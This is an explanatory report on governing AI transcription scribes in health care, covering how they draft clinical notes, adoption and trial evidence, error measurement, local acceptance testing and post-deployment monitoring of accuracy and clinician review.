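# Governance requirements for AI transcription in health care: monitoring, bias audit, clinician review and patient rights

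## How AI scribes work and what governing them involves

An AI scribe is software that records a clinical conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note or letter, which the clinician checks and signs. Americans often call it an ambient scribe, while people in the UK usually call it ambient voice technology (AVT). Hospitals buy it to cut paperwork. Clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour of direct clinical time, according to an estimate cited in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026).

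Governing an AI scribe means deciding who checks whether it works and which patients it works for, how carefully clinicians must read its drafts, and what patients have a right to know and refuse. The vendor that supplies the scribe shares this job with the deployer, the health organisation that uses it. Elsayed (2026) argued in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* that health organisations have no standard requirements on any of these points.

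### From the conversation to the record

Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who reports chest pain early on, tells a story about a grandchild's soccer game, and only then mentions being short of breath. Suppose the patient's daughter is also in the room and an AI scribe is running on the doctor's phone.

An AI scribe first records the visit through a microphone, and no later stage can recover what the microphone misses. Elsayed lists ventilation, corridor noise, alarms, echo, and the microphone's distance and angle as causes of poor speech recognition. The deployer is mostly responsible for fixing these problems because it runs the rooms, though the doctor decides where to place the phone. A microphone also cannot capture a wince or a slumped posture, which a human scribe in the room might have written down.

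Speech recognition then turns the audio into a written transcript, a stage the vendor controls. Engineers usually score the transcript by word error rate (WER), the number of words the software substitutes, deletes or inserts divided by the number of words spoken. A transcript with a low WER can still contain a dangerous mistake. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) describes a case from older dictation software in which "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow" and the patient had an unnecessary procedure.

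The vendor also controls diarisation, which is the labelling of each stretch of speech with the person who spoke it. Current systems do this unreliably when several people talk. If a patient's daughter says that she herself had palpitations last year and the software labels her words as the patient's, the palpitations become part of the patient's history.

Next, a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it, writes the summary, a step that dictation software doesn't have. The model has to drop the soccer game and put the breathlessness beside the chest pain, and it can make mistakes in what it leaves out or regroups. An omission is relevant information from the consultation that is missing from the note. A hallucination is content that nothing in the consultation supports, and Topaz and colleagues give the example of physical examinations that never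 took place. The vendor controls the model and can change it at any time, while the deployer has some influence through the note templates that the text must fit. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2, and that the health system has no control over sudden updates and gets no notice of them.

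The model produces a draft note. The doctor reads, corrects and signs it, and the signed text is the final note. The well-known weakness of this review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The doctor is formally in charge of the review, but the employer's appointment schedule largely determines how much time there is for it. Elsayed points out that clinicians are legally responsible for the note's accuracy, even though vendors control the system's design, updates and data handling.

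Some scribes write directly into the electronic health record, while others produce text that the clinician pastes in. The deployer and the record system's supplier control the connection between the scribe and the record. An error that reaches the record tends to stay there, because clinicians copy old notes into new ones.

After that, people who weren't at the visit use the note. Coders bill from it, and analysts feed it into quality dashboards, disease registries and models that predict which patients will deteriorate. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, argue that an AI scribe's errors may be more uniform across patients than a clinician's and harder to spot, so they pass unnoticed into all these uses. Their argument is conceptual, and they concede that ordinary notes are full of errors too. AI scribes can also make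 notes better suited to reuse. In a sample of 6,110 notes from the University of Wisconsin's health system, Afshar and Baumann report that AI-drafted notes scored 6.87 out of 10 for agreement between the documentation and the billed diagnosis, against 5.94 for notes that people wrote unaided. Still, once an error reaches a dashboard, it is hard to tell whether it came from the recording, the model or a clinician's hurried review unless someone kept evidence from each stage.

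### How widely clinicians use them

In June 2025, 1,744 (62.6%) of the 2,784 US hospitals that run on Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records, belonged to a health system that had an AI scribe or was installing one. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, which reports these figures, also found that adoption was higher at non-profit hospitals than at for-profit ones (70.2% against 28.8%), and higher at hospitals with strong finances than at those with weak ones, after adjustment for other hospital characteristics. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of installations, so a fault in one vendor's update could affect many hospitals at once. HIT Consultant (2026) reported a market-research survey of executives at 120 US health systems that put adoption of AI note-taking at 68%.

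Individual doctors report lower use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February 2026, 28% said they used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category is broader than AI scribes, so the share using a scribe may be smaller.

The two sets of numbers are compatible, because a hospital can hold licences that few of its staff use. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes one academic emergency department that used its scribe in 976 of 8,740 eligible encounters (11.2%), with a tenth of the users accounting for 70.5% of those. At Wisconsin, by contrast, Afshar and Baumann report that 556 clinicians had access and that 64.2% of the notes where an AI draft was possible started from one. For governance, the share of notes that started as AI drafts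 is more useful than the number of clinicians with access, because it shows how much the record relies on machine drafting.

### What the randomised trials found

Rules that make AI scribes safer could also cancel out their benefit, so the size of that benefit matters. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials published in the journal *NEJM AI* in late 2025.

Majid Afshar's team at Wisconsin gave Abridge's scribe to 66 outpatient clinicians in a stepped-wedge design. The team randomly assigned them to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week study, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The two main outcomes were professional fulfilment and a burnout score that combines exhaustion with disengagement from work. According to Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, the burnout score fell by 0.44 points on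 a scale of 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), a drop of nearly a fifth. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but the p-value of 0.04 missed the study's significance threshold of 0.025, which was stricter than usual because the team had split the standard 5% allowance for false positives between the two main outcomes.

Time in notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 21 minutes) per working day. Afshar and Baumann removed the top 0.5% of readings to check whether a few extreme ones had produced this result, and the saving was still 0.34 hours. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives a 30-minute reduction in work outside working hours, but without the top 3% of readings this reduction shrank to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and was no longer statistically significant.

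The other trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), was led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles. It randomised 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. Nabla users cut their time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users showed no significant change (a 1.7% fall, with an interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise). Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla interval just included zero. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so these averages probably understate the effect on someone who uses one all day. They reported "occasionally" encountering clinically significant inaccuracies, meaning errors that could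 affect a patient's care.

Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and burnout is self-reported, so some of the improvement may come from expecting the scribe to help. Non-randomised studies have had mixed results. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no control group, the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, burnout did not change significantly. Most doctors in that pilot believed they were saving hours a week outside clinic, while the system's logs showed 13.6 minutes a day saved on writing notes. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the certainty of the evidence on AI scribes as limited, partly because most of it concerns two products and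 partly because the range of burnout effects expected in a new setting includes no effect.

AI scribes save a small amount of time in some settings. The median clinician in the Wisconsin trial saw 50 patients a week, or ten a day over a five-day week, so saving 21 minutes a day works out to about two minutes per patient. A rule that added two minutes of checking to every note would use up the whole saving. Scribes might still reduce burnout, however. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-authored a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the minutes saved probably do not fully explain the changes in burnout. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians described less mental load and more attention to the patient, which may also have helped. If that is right, a few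 extra minutes of checking would do less damage than a rule that sent doctors back to typing while the patient talks.

### Software, people and institutions together

Researchers call a system socio-technical when its results depend on software, people, workflow and institutions together, so testing any one of them alone can miss a fault. While preparing its trial, the Wisconsin team audited how accurately notes documented diagnosis codes, the standard labels that hospitals use for billing and statistics. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to a note template cut that accuracy from 79% to 35%. Tests of the vendor's speech recognition alone could have missed this problem. Accuracy returned to its old level after the team redesigned the template and trained the users.

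Elsayed builds a six-layer framework on this idea. The layers are not ranked, and problems in any layer can spread to the others in either direction.

| Layer | Main risks | Controls that Elsayed proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure | Noise, unequal accuracy across kinds of speech, drift (a change in performance over time) | Local validation, equity testing, continuous monitoring |
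| Human interaction and workflow | Complacency, incomplete review, errors that spread | Minimum review standards, training, error reporting |
| Ethics, transparency and autonomy | Thin disclosure, opt-outs that are hard to use | Standard patient information, explicit consent, alternative documentation such as typing or a human scribe |
| Organisational governance | Opaque vendors, unclear accountability | Contract terms on data, an accountability matrix, an oversight committee |
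| Law and regulation | Unclear retention of recordings, weak access controls | Data minimisation, retention schedules, logging |
| Sociocultural trust | Patients who hold back, loss of legitimacy | Open communication, monitoring of trust |

According to Elsayed, health organisations lack standardised requirements across these layers for monitoring performance, evaluating bias, informing patients and overseeing clinicians' review, and for patients' rights, including the right to opt out or have the note written another way. But individual health systems do have their own rules, and Wisconsin's are fairly elaborate.

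The paper is a structured narrative synthesis and was not meant to be exhaustive. Elsayed searched the literature from 2015 to 2025, grouped the recurring risks by hand into themes, and matched each theme with controls that other people had reported or proposed. Elsayed worked alone, so no second reader independently coded the sources, and the paper contains no deployment data. It gives a reasonable overview of what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often those problems occur or whether any control in the table works.

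### The five parts of a usable requirement

Most of those controls are also too loose to enforce. Take "continuous performance monitoring". A hospital that glances at a usage chart once a year could claim to comply, and so could one that audits a hundred notes a week. For an outsider to be able to tell whether a deployer has met a requirement, it needs five parts:

1. Who is responsible: a named post in a named organisation, because vendor, deployer and clinician each control different stages.
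2. What that person measures, on which notes and how often.
3. The threshold, meaning the result that counts as a problem.
4. What happens when a result crosses the threshold, and how soon.
5. What evidence the organisation keeps, so that someone else can check the first four.

"Monitor performance" covers about half of the second part, and the Wisconsin case shows what the rest could look like. The accuracy figures below come from that case, but the job title, sampling interval and deadlines are only examples.

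| Part | A complete version of "monitor performance" |
|---|---|
| Responsible | The deployer's head of clinical documentation |
| Measure | Accuracy of diagnosis-code documentation in a random sample of AI-drafted notes, every month and after any change of template or software |
| Threshold | Below 72%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval around the 79% baseline |
| Action | Find the cause within five working days; withdraw the template or pause the update until a new sample is back above 72% |
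| Evidence | The sampled notes and their scores, the date of the decision, and a per-encounter record for each note |

A per-encounter record documents the consent, software version, settings and review that applied to one consultation. Without these records, the head of documentation would know that accuracy had fallen to 35% but might not know that the inaccurate notes shared a template.

Each part involves a choice that someone can dispute. If true accuracy stayed at 79%, a sample the size of Wisconsin's would still fall below 72% by chance about one time in forty, which means a false alarm roughly every three years with monthly audits. A stricter threshold would catch smaller declines but raise more false alarms, and every investigation takes time from the same staff the scribe is supposed to relieve. The measure can also be disputed, because a note can have an accurate diagnosis code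 and still leave out an allergy.

Elsayed comes closest to a full requirement on clinician review, suggesting that clinicians check at least the medication list, the problems, the plan and the key negatives (symptoms the patient does not have) before they sign the note. This specifies who should check and what they should check, but not how a hospital would know that anyone had done so, how many missed errors would be too many, or what should happen to a clinician, or to a clinic's schedule, when there are too many.

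## Testing the accuracy of notes before deployment

Before a hospital lets an AI scribe draft its records, it needs to know how often the drafts contain errors and how serious those errors could be. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* that vendors often mention internal quality checks but publish no performance figures that would let a buyer weigh the risks. The hospital therefore has to run its own test or find an independent one, and the results depend heavily on what the tester counts as an error.

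### Word error rate

Written as a formula, word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N the words spoken.

Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally, so a transcript with a lower WER can be less safe. Suppose a doctor says "Do not take ibuprofen with this" and the software drops "not". A 13-minute visit contains roughly 2,000 words, so if the rest of the transcript is right, the WER is 1/2,000, or 0.05%. Another transcript of the same visit might lose 100 filler words but get every clinical word right. It would be safer, yet its WER would be 5%. Leaving filler out of the count doesn't fully fix this, because "mm-hm" may be the patient's whole answer to a question about allergies.

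WER also measures errors only in the transcript, but the clinician signs the note. Anderson's team played recordings of 14 simulated outpatient visits to five scribes, four commercial (A to D) and one free (E), and checked the transcripts and notes separately. The commercial scribes' transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, but only 19.5% of these, fewer than three per visit, reached it. The notes averaged 16.4 errors each, so most of these errors probably arose when the language model wrote the note. A buyer would have learned little about the notes of scribes A and C by comparing their transcripts. Scribe C made about three times as many transcript errors as scribe A (20.9 against 6.5 per visit), yet its notes had fewer potentially harmful errors (1.4 against 2.6), though the difference between the notes could be due to chance.

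### Measures that look at content

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a typical content error at a National Academies workshop in April 2026. A patient was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and a decision was made to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

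Suppose the transcript was perfect and the language model made the mistake. The common measures would treat it very differently.

| Measure | Calculation | Effect of the tacrolimus error |
|---|---|---|
| WER | Wrong, dropped and added words ÷ words spoken | None |
| Medical-term recall | Medical terms captured ÷ medical terms in a reference transcript | None, because "tacrolimus" is in the note |
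| Omission rate | Relevant facts missing from the note ÷ relevant facts in the consultation | One omission, if the tester had listed the decision to stop as a fact |
| Hallucination rate | Unsupported statements ÷ all statements in the note | One hallucination, if the tester counts a reversed instruction as unsupported |
| Harmful errors per note | Errors above a set level of potential harm ÷ number of notes | One error, probably near the top of the scale |

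The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American association of health systems and technology companies, recommends measuring medical-term recall in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. The recommendation draws partly on an evaluation framework that Wang and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. CHAI wants separate figures for diagnoses, medications, procedures, laboratory tests, symptoms and allergies. It suggests 90% as a possible local target and asks testers to escalate any missed high-risk drug, allergy, diagnosis or follow-up instruction. The escalation rule matters more than the target, since a scribe with 90% recall could still omit one drug in ten.

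Evaluators must decide which facts a note should contain before they can calculate an omission rate. For each case, Anderson's team used a rubric of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up from the recordings. CHAI suggests a separate count for context, such as a patient's worries or circumstances at home, which a rubric of medical facts would miss. Rubrics can also miss reasoning. Yazdany compared one of her old treatment plans, which explained why she was prioritizing a lower steroid dose, with a scribe's plan that listed only drugs and doses. She now writes that part of the note herself because writing it is how she thinks the case through.

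Hallucination rates are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Topaz and colleagues note that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include inconsistencies and omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study at UC Davis Health in California, Taylor (2026) separated hallucinations, which nobody had discussed, from "accidental inclusions", meaning information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. The tacrolimus error would probably be an accidental inclusion there, since the doctor and patient discussed the drug. Anderson's team sorted errors into omissions, commissions (wrong content) and partly correct entries, so the same error would probably be a commission. A hospital should write down how to classify such errors, with examples, before anyone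 starts scoring.

### Grading errors by potential harm

A total error count gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a missed allergy. Anderson's team therefore had two clinicians rate the severity of each error from 0 to 4, where 4 means a risk of death, on a scale adapted from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They classed errors with an average rating of 2 or more as moderate to severe.

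The clinicians agreed on 98.1% of ratings, but the team counted any two scores within one point as agreement. Scores of 1 and 2 for the same error therefore counted as agreement, even though the cutoff between low and moderate harm falls between them. A hospital that bases its pass mark on a cutoff like this should measure how often its raters place an error on the same side of it.

UC Davis had the doctor who saw the patient rate each mistake from 0 to 5. Doctors gave a 2 to a note that reported an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart). An invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain got a 4, and a false statement that the patient should continue the current metformin dose got a 5. The treating doctor knows how each mistake could have affected that patient, but another doctor might rate it differently.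 Taylor advises other institutions to calibrate the scale locally.

### Error rates in simulated and real visits

In Anderson's test, 26.3% of the key facts were missing from the notes or wrong, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The two clinicians judged that an average of 3.0 errors per case could cause moderate or severe harm, with 0 to 21 such errors in individual notes. The free scribe raised these averages. Its error rate was 46.1%, while the commercial scribes had rates of 16.7% to 23.3% and averaged 2.2 potentially harmful errors per case.

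Medication errors were the most common. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor ordered immediate admission and intravenous antibiotics, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection. The clinicians rated this the only error that carried a risk of death. All five scribes got the same fact right only 35.8% of the time, so a study of one product does not reliably predict how accurate another will be.

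Taylor's figures from real visits look far better than Anderson's. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of these, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error of severity 4 or 5, meaning it could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Errors of severity 3 or higher totaled 59, or 0.17 per note, about one-eighteenth of Anderson's 3.0 per note.

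Much of this gap comes from how the two teams counted omissions. The UC Davis team asked doctors whether a draft contained any omission, so five omissions in one draft counted once. The team defined an omission as something the doctor would have included, while Anderson's graders checked drafts against a fixed list. The UC Davis doctors also relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and a doctor who has forgotten a symptom can't report that the scribe left it out. The doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

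The visits differed too. Anderson's scripts included emergencies, such as sepsis and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which almost any missing fact is dangerous, while most of the UC Davis drafts came from family doctors and internists. But Anderson's recordings had no background noise and were played in a quiet room with the phone about a foot from the loudspeaker, which should have made the scribes' job easier. Taylor's numbers probably undercount errors, and Anderson's are probably higher than an ordinary clinic should expect.

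Both studies scored drafts, not the final notes that affect patients. Anderson and colleagues cite a review of older dictation software that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes, a range so wide that it mostly reflects differences in method. Anderson told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that no current research examined the note after the clinician had edited it.

### Comparing AI notes with clinicians' notes

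Clinicians also leave things out of records, so an AI scribe's error rate alone can't show whether it makes them worse. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home-care nurses in which about half of the patient problems discussed aloud never reached the record. The nurses omitted some of these deliberately because they judged them minor or outside their role. A scribe that misses a quarter of the facts on a scoring rubric may therefore be better or worse than the person it replaces.

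Ashok Reddy's team at the Veterans Health Administration ran the strongest direct comparison of AI and clinician notes so far, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored them out of 50 with a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which covers ten qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

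The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. For a patient with acute low back pain, they averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes averaged 20.3. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were wider in visits with background noise or a speaker in a medical mask. However, the clinicians wrote from recordings outside a real clinic, so their notes may have been better than those they would write between patients. Each case also had only about three human notes, and the team's contracts prevented it from interpreting the results for individual products.

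By contrast, a smaller comparison in a working outpatient clinic favoured AI notes overall. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair covering one appointment. AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). AI notes can also be compared with those of human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes such a comparison over 710 emergency visits, in which the notes were of similar quality for adults but the AI notes were worse for children.

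Reddy's results and the clinic's may conflict partly because of differences in the human-written notes, since a clinician working from a recording with no patients waiting is harder for AI to outperform than one at the end of a shift. For a hospital, the relevant baseline is the notes its own clinicians write under their usual time pressure.

All these comparisons rely on general quality scores, which can hide serious errors. The free scribe in Anderson's comparison got nearly half of the key facts wrong but still averaged 32.3 out of 45 on the PDQI-9, against 39.4 for the best scribe. Its points for concise, well-organised prose made up for much of what was missing. A test should report the number of harmful errors separately from the quality score, so that good writing can't offset an error such as a wrong drug.

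### Ontario's procurement test

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) showed that Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes but barely used the results. The agency had approved 20 vendors from which health care providers could buy. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from two health organisations assessed the resulting notes.

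All 20 approved vendors submitted notes with errors. Twelve vendors' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording. Nine vendors' notes contained hallucinations, including blood tests that nobody had mentioned and the words "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses.

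These errors had little effect on who won approval. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points (4%), while a domestic presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). Bidders needed 371 points overall but no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

Vendors also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited anything, but a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. The Auditor General recommended that future purchases give accuracy more weight, set a minimum score for it, and require live demonstrations. Ontario doctors who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the reliance on vendors' unverified statements was a more important finding than the hallucinations that made the headlines.

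### A local acceptance test

A deployer could avoid most of these problems by requiring a scribe to pass an acceptance test before clinicians use it on patients. The deployer's head of clinical documentation should run the test, and the vendor should not handle the recordings or the notes. The design below combines features of the published studies, and its numbers are examples.

The hospital scripts about 20 visits from the specialties that will use the scribe and hires actors to play the patients. The scripts should include known traps, such as a drug that the doctor stops, an allergy mentioned in passing, a relative who describes her own symptoms and a patient who changes an answer. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* is a good model. Sixteen specialists from four fields saw actors in a Veterans Health Administration simulation centre while two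 scribes recorded each visit at once, and some scenarios added an interpreter, a family member or a noisy interruption. A hospital should go further and use its own consulting rooms and phones, placing the phones where doctors normally put them. It also needs new recordings, because vendors may have trained their products on public ones, as *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* warns. Twenty visits are too few to compare groups of speakers, so that comparison needs a separate audit.

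A professional transcriber produces the reference transcript from a separate, high-quality recording, and a second listener checks the drug names, doses and negations. Two clinicians then write the rubric before they see any notes.

To provide a human baseline, two clinicians act out each scenario in turn. One writes the note unaided and the other edits the AI scribe's draft, both in the time a normal appointment allows. Each scenario then has a raw draft, an edited note and a human note, which together supply the evidence on edited notes that Anderson found missing.

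Language models can produce different notes from the same conversation. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT wrote notes from the same transcripts three times, and only 53% of the clinical facts were correct in all three versions. The hospital should run each recording three times and score all three drafts, which also prevents anyone from picking only the best one.

Staff put every note into the same template and remove any sign of its origin. Two clinicians from the specialty then score each note without knowing who or what wrote it. They may still recognise AI prose, so the hospital can check whether the blinding worked by asking them to guess each note's author.

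Setting the pass mark is the hardest part of testing. Requiring drafts to have no potentially harmful errors would exclude every product in Anderson's test, since even the best one averaged 1.4 per case. CHAI suggests that the rate in drafts should be "materially below" 3.0 per case, but the free scribe inflated that figure, and most of the commercial scribes were already below it. CHAI also proposes comparing the share of notes that have at least one clinically significant error with Anderson's 26.3%. The two aren't comparable, because 26.3% is the share of facts that were missing or wrong. A scribe could put a significant error in every note and still have fewer than 26.3% of the facts missing or wrong.

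A better approach is to compare edited AI notes with notes written by clinicians, as CHAI proposes elsewhere for AI summaries. CHAI asks for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI notes can be worse than the clinicians' notes by no more than a margin chosen in advance. Suppose the margin is 0.3 points on a five-point scale for completeness and correctness. If AI notes average 0.1 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 lower to 0.05 higher, the scribe passes. If the interval extends to 0.4 lower, it fails, because the true difference could exceed the margin.

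| What the raters score | Example pass mark | Action after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed instructions, wrong drugs or doses, and missed allergies in edited notes | None | No launch until the hospital finds the cause and repeats the test |
| Other moderate-to-severe errors in edited notes | No more per note than in human notes, within a margin set in advance | Change the template, training or review time, then retest |
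| Completeness and correctness of edited notes | Non-inferior to human notes, with a margin of 0.3 out of 5 | No launch in the specialties that failed |
| Potentially harmful errors in raw drafts | No more than clinicians reliably caught in the test | Reject the product or ask the vendor to fix it |

A test of 20 scenarios can expose a bad product, but it can't show that serious errors are rare. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, a test of two notes has about a 90% chance of finding none, and a test of 14 notes has a 47% chance. When a sample contains no serious errors, the highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of notes. Sixty notes without a serious error are therefore compatible with a true rate of 5%, and bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 notes. Three runs of one recording don't count as three notes in this calculation, because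 they share the same conversation.

The scripted test should therefore lead to a small pilot with real patients, in which doctors report errors as they did at UC Davis. The survey there took a median of 38 seconds per note, so collecting a few hundred reports is practical. User satisfaction is no substitute for these reports. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers evaluate these tools, points out that much user feedback comes from people who used a prototype or tried a tool only briefly.

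The hospital keeps the recordings, rubrics, notes and scores, along with the software version and settings, because the results apply only to the version tested. Since the patients were actors, the hospital can keep the recordings without storing real patients' medical information, and can replay them to test the software after an update.

### Automated grading

Clinicians' time is the main resource such a test requires, so hospitals have a strong reason to automate the scoring. Older automated scores, such as ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a note shares with a reference note. Like WER, they can understate a serious error, because a note with "continue tacrolimus" can match a reference with "stop tacrolimus" in every word but one.

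For a more useful check, a tester can give a language model the reference transcript, the rubric and the note, and ask whether the note includes each fact on the rubric and whether the transcript supports each statement in the note. A person has to produce the reference transcript. If the model uses the scribe's own transcript and the scribe has dropped a "not", the note will match the transcript and the model will miss the error. According to Yazdany's slides, UCSF is building language models to tag critical safety events in the feedback doctors send through the scribe's app. That is easier than grading notes, because a doctor has already noticed the problem.

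Overall agreement with clinicians is a poor way to judge an automated grader. A program that approved every note would have agreed with the UC Davis doctors on 94.7% of drafts and missed all 19 with serious errors. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero for that program. The hospital also needs to know how often the grader flags the serious errors that clinicians find, and how many sound notes it flags by mistake. Two clinicians should score the same notes independently, since a grader can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

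Even the UC Davis sample would be small for measuring a grader's detection rate. If a grader caught 17 of the 19 serious drafts, its true detection rate could be from about 67% to 99%. A hospital can get a more precise estimate by planting errors in good notes, for example by deleting an allergy, changing a dose or turning "stop" into "continue". Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so clinicians should still read a random sample of the notes the grader passes.

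## Monitoring performance after deployment

An acceptance test covers one version of the software, used with particular templates by particular doctors. All of these can change once the scribe is in daily use, so the deployer has to keep measuring performance and decide in advance which results will require action.

### Why performance changes

Performance can change substantially when vendors update their language models. Canvas Medical, which sells electronic health records, makes Hyperscribe, an AI agent that listens to consultations and enters structured updates in the patient's chart. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases. The first four had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth, which ran on newer underlying models, scored 95%. A hospital that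 received this update without notice would have been using a different product from the one it had tested, and the next update could make performance worse.

Hospitals also cause changes themselves. The University of Wisconsin's usual note template listed the diagnoses the doctor had entered for the visit, as a reminder to document the evidence for each. The template for AI-drafted notes left this list out, and *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* traces the collapse in coding accuracy to that omission. Nobody had changed the AI model. Coders found the fault by reading the notes from 797 visits, and the team put the list back less than four weeks after the first clinicians got their licences.

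A scribe may also do worse when new specialties start using it. At UC Davis, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their drafts, while family doctors changed 8.3%. Only 21 of the notes came from ear, nose and throat, so the gap could reflect one or two doctors' habits. Even so, a test with family doctors is weak evidence of how well a scribe will work in a surgical clinic.

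Finally, clinicians may check drafts less carefully as they get used to the tool. Suppose that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis. If clinicians catch nine in ten of these errors, about 0.5% of final notes will contain one. If they later catch only seven in ten, the figure will triple to 1.6%, even though the software performs as well as before.

### Signals that cost little

Edit distance is the number of words a clinician adds, deletes or replaces in the draft note to produce the final note. The vendor at UC Davis divided this number by the length of the final note. The median was 9%, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

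A low figure can mean a good draft or a careless review. Edit distance also ignores how much each word matters. In a 400-word note, changing "continue tacrolimus" to "stop tacrolimus" is an edit of 0.25%, while rewriting a paragraph for style might be an edit of 20%. Taylor recommends tracking both the share of heavily edited notes and the share with no edits. These trends become much easier to interpret next to an error rate from expert review:

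| Edits | Serious errors in sampled drafts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | The drafts are improving |
| Falling | Steady | Clinicians are checking less, or have stopped correcting style |
| Rising | Rising | The drafts are getting worse |
| Rising | Steady | New users, or a template that doesn't suit them |

A hospital that relies on the vendor for data on clinicians' edits may not get it. The UC Davis vendor could supply note-level data for only 960 of 7,545 notes because of technical problems. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. To do this for edits, a hospital only needs to keep each draft and compare it with the signed note.

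Complaints are also easy to collect, and they describe real problems. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that doctors at UCSF sent through their scribe's app. Of the 390 comments about safety, the largest group (18.5%) concerned medication problems, such as wrong doses or vague instructions for tapering a drug.

The comments are nearly useless, though, as a measure of how often errors happen. Doctors commented on only 467 of 50,123 encounters (0.93%). Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, while one sent 151 comments. The second-largest group of complaints was about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many of them. If UCSF's drafts had contained serious errors as often as UC Davis's, there would have been more than 2,600 of them. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without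 reporting it.

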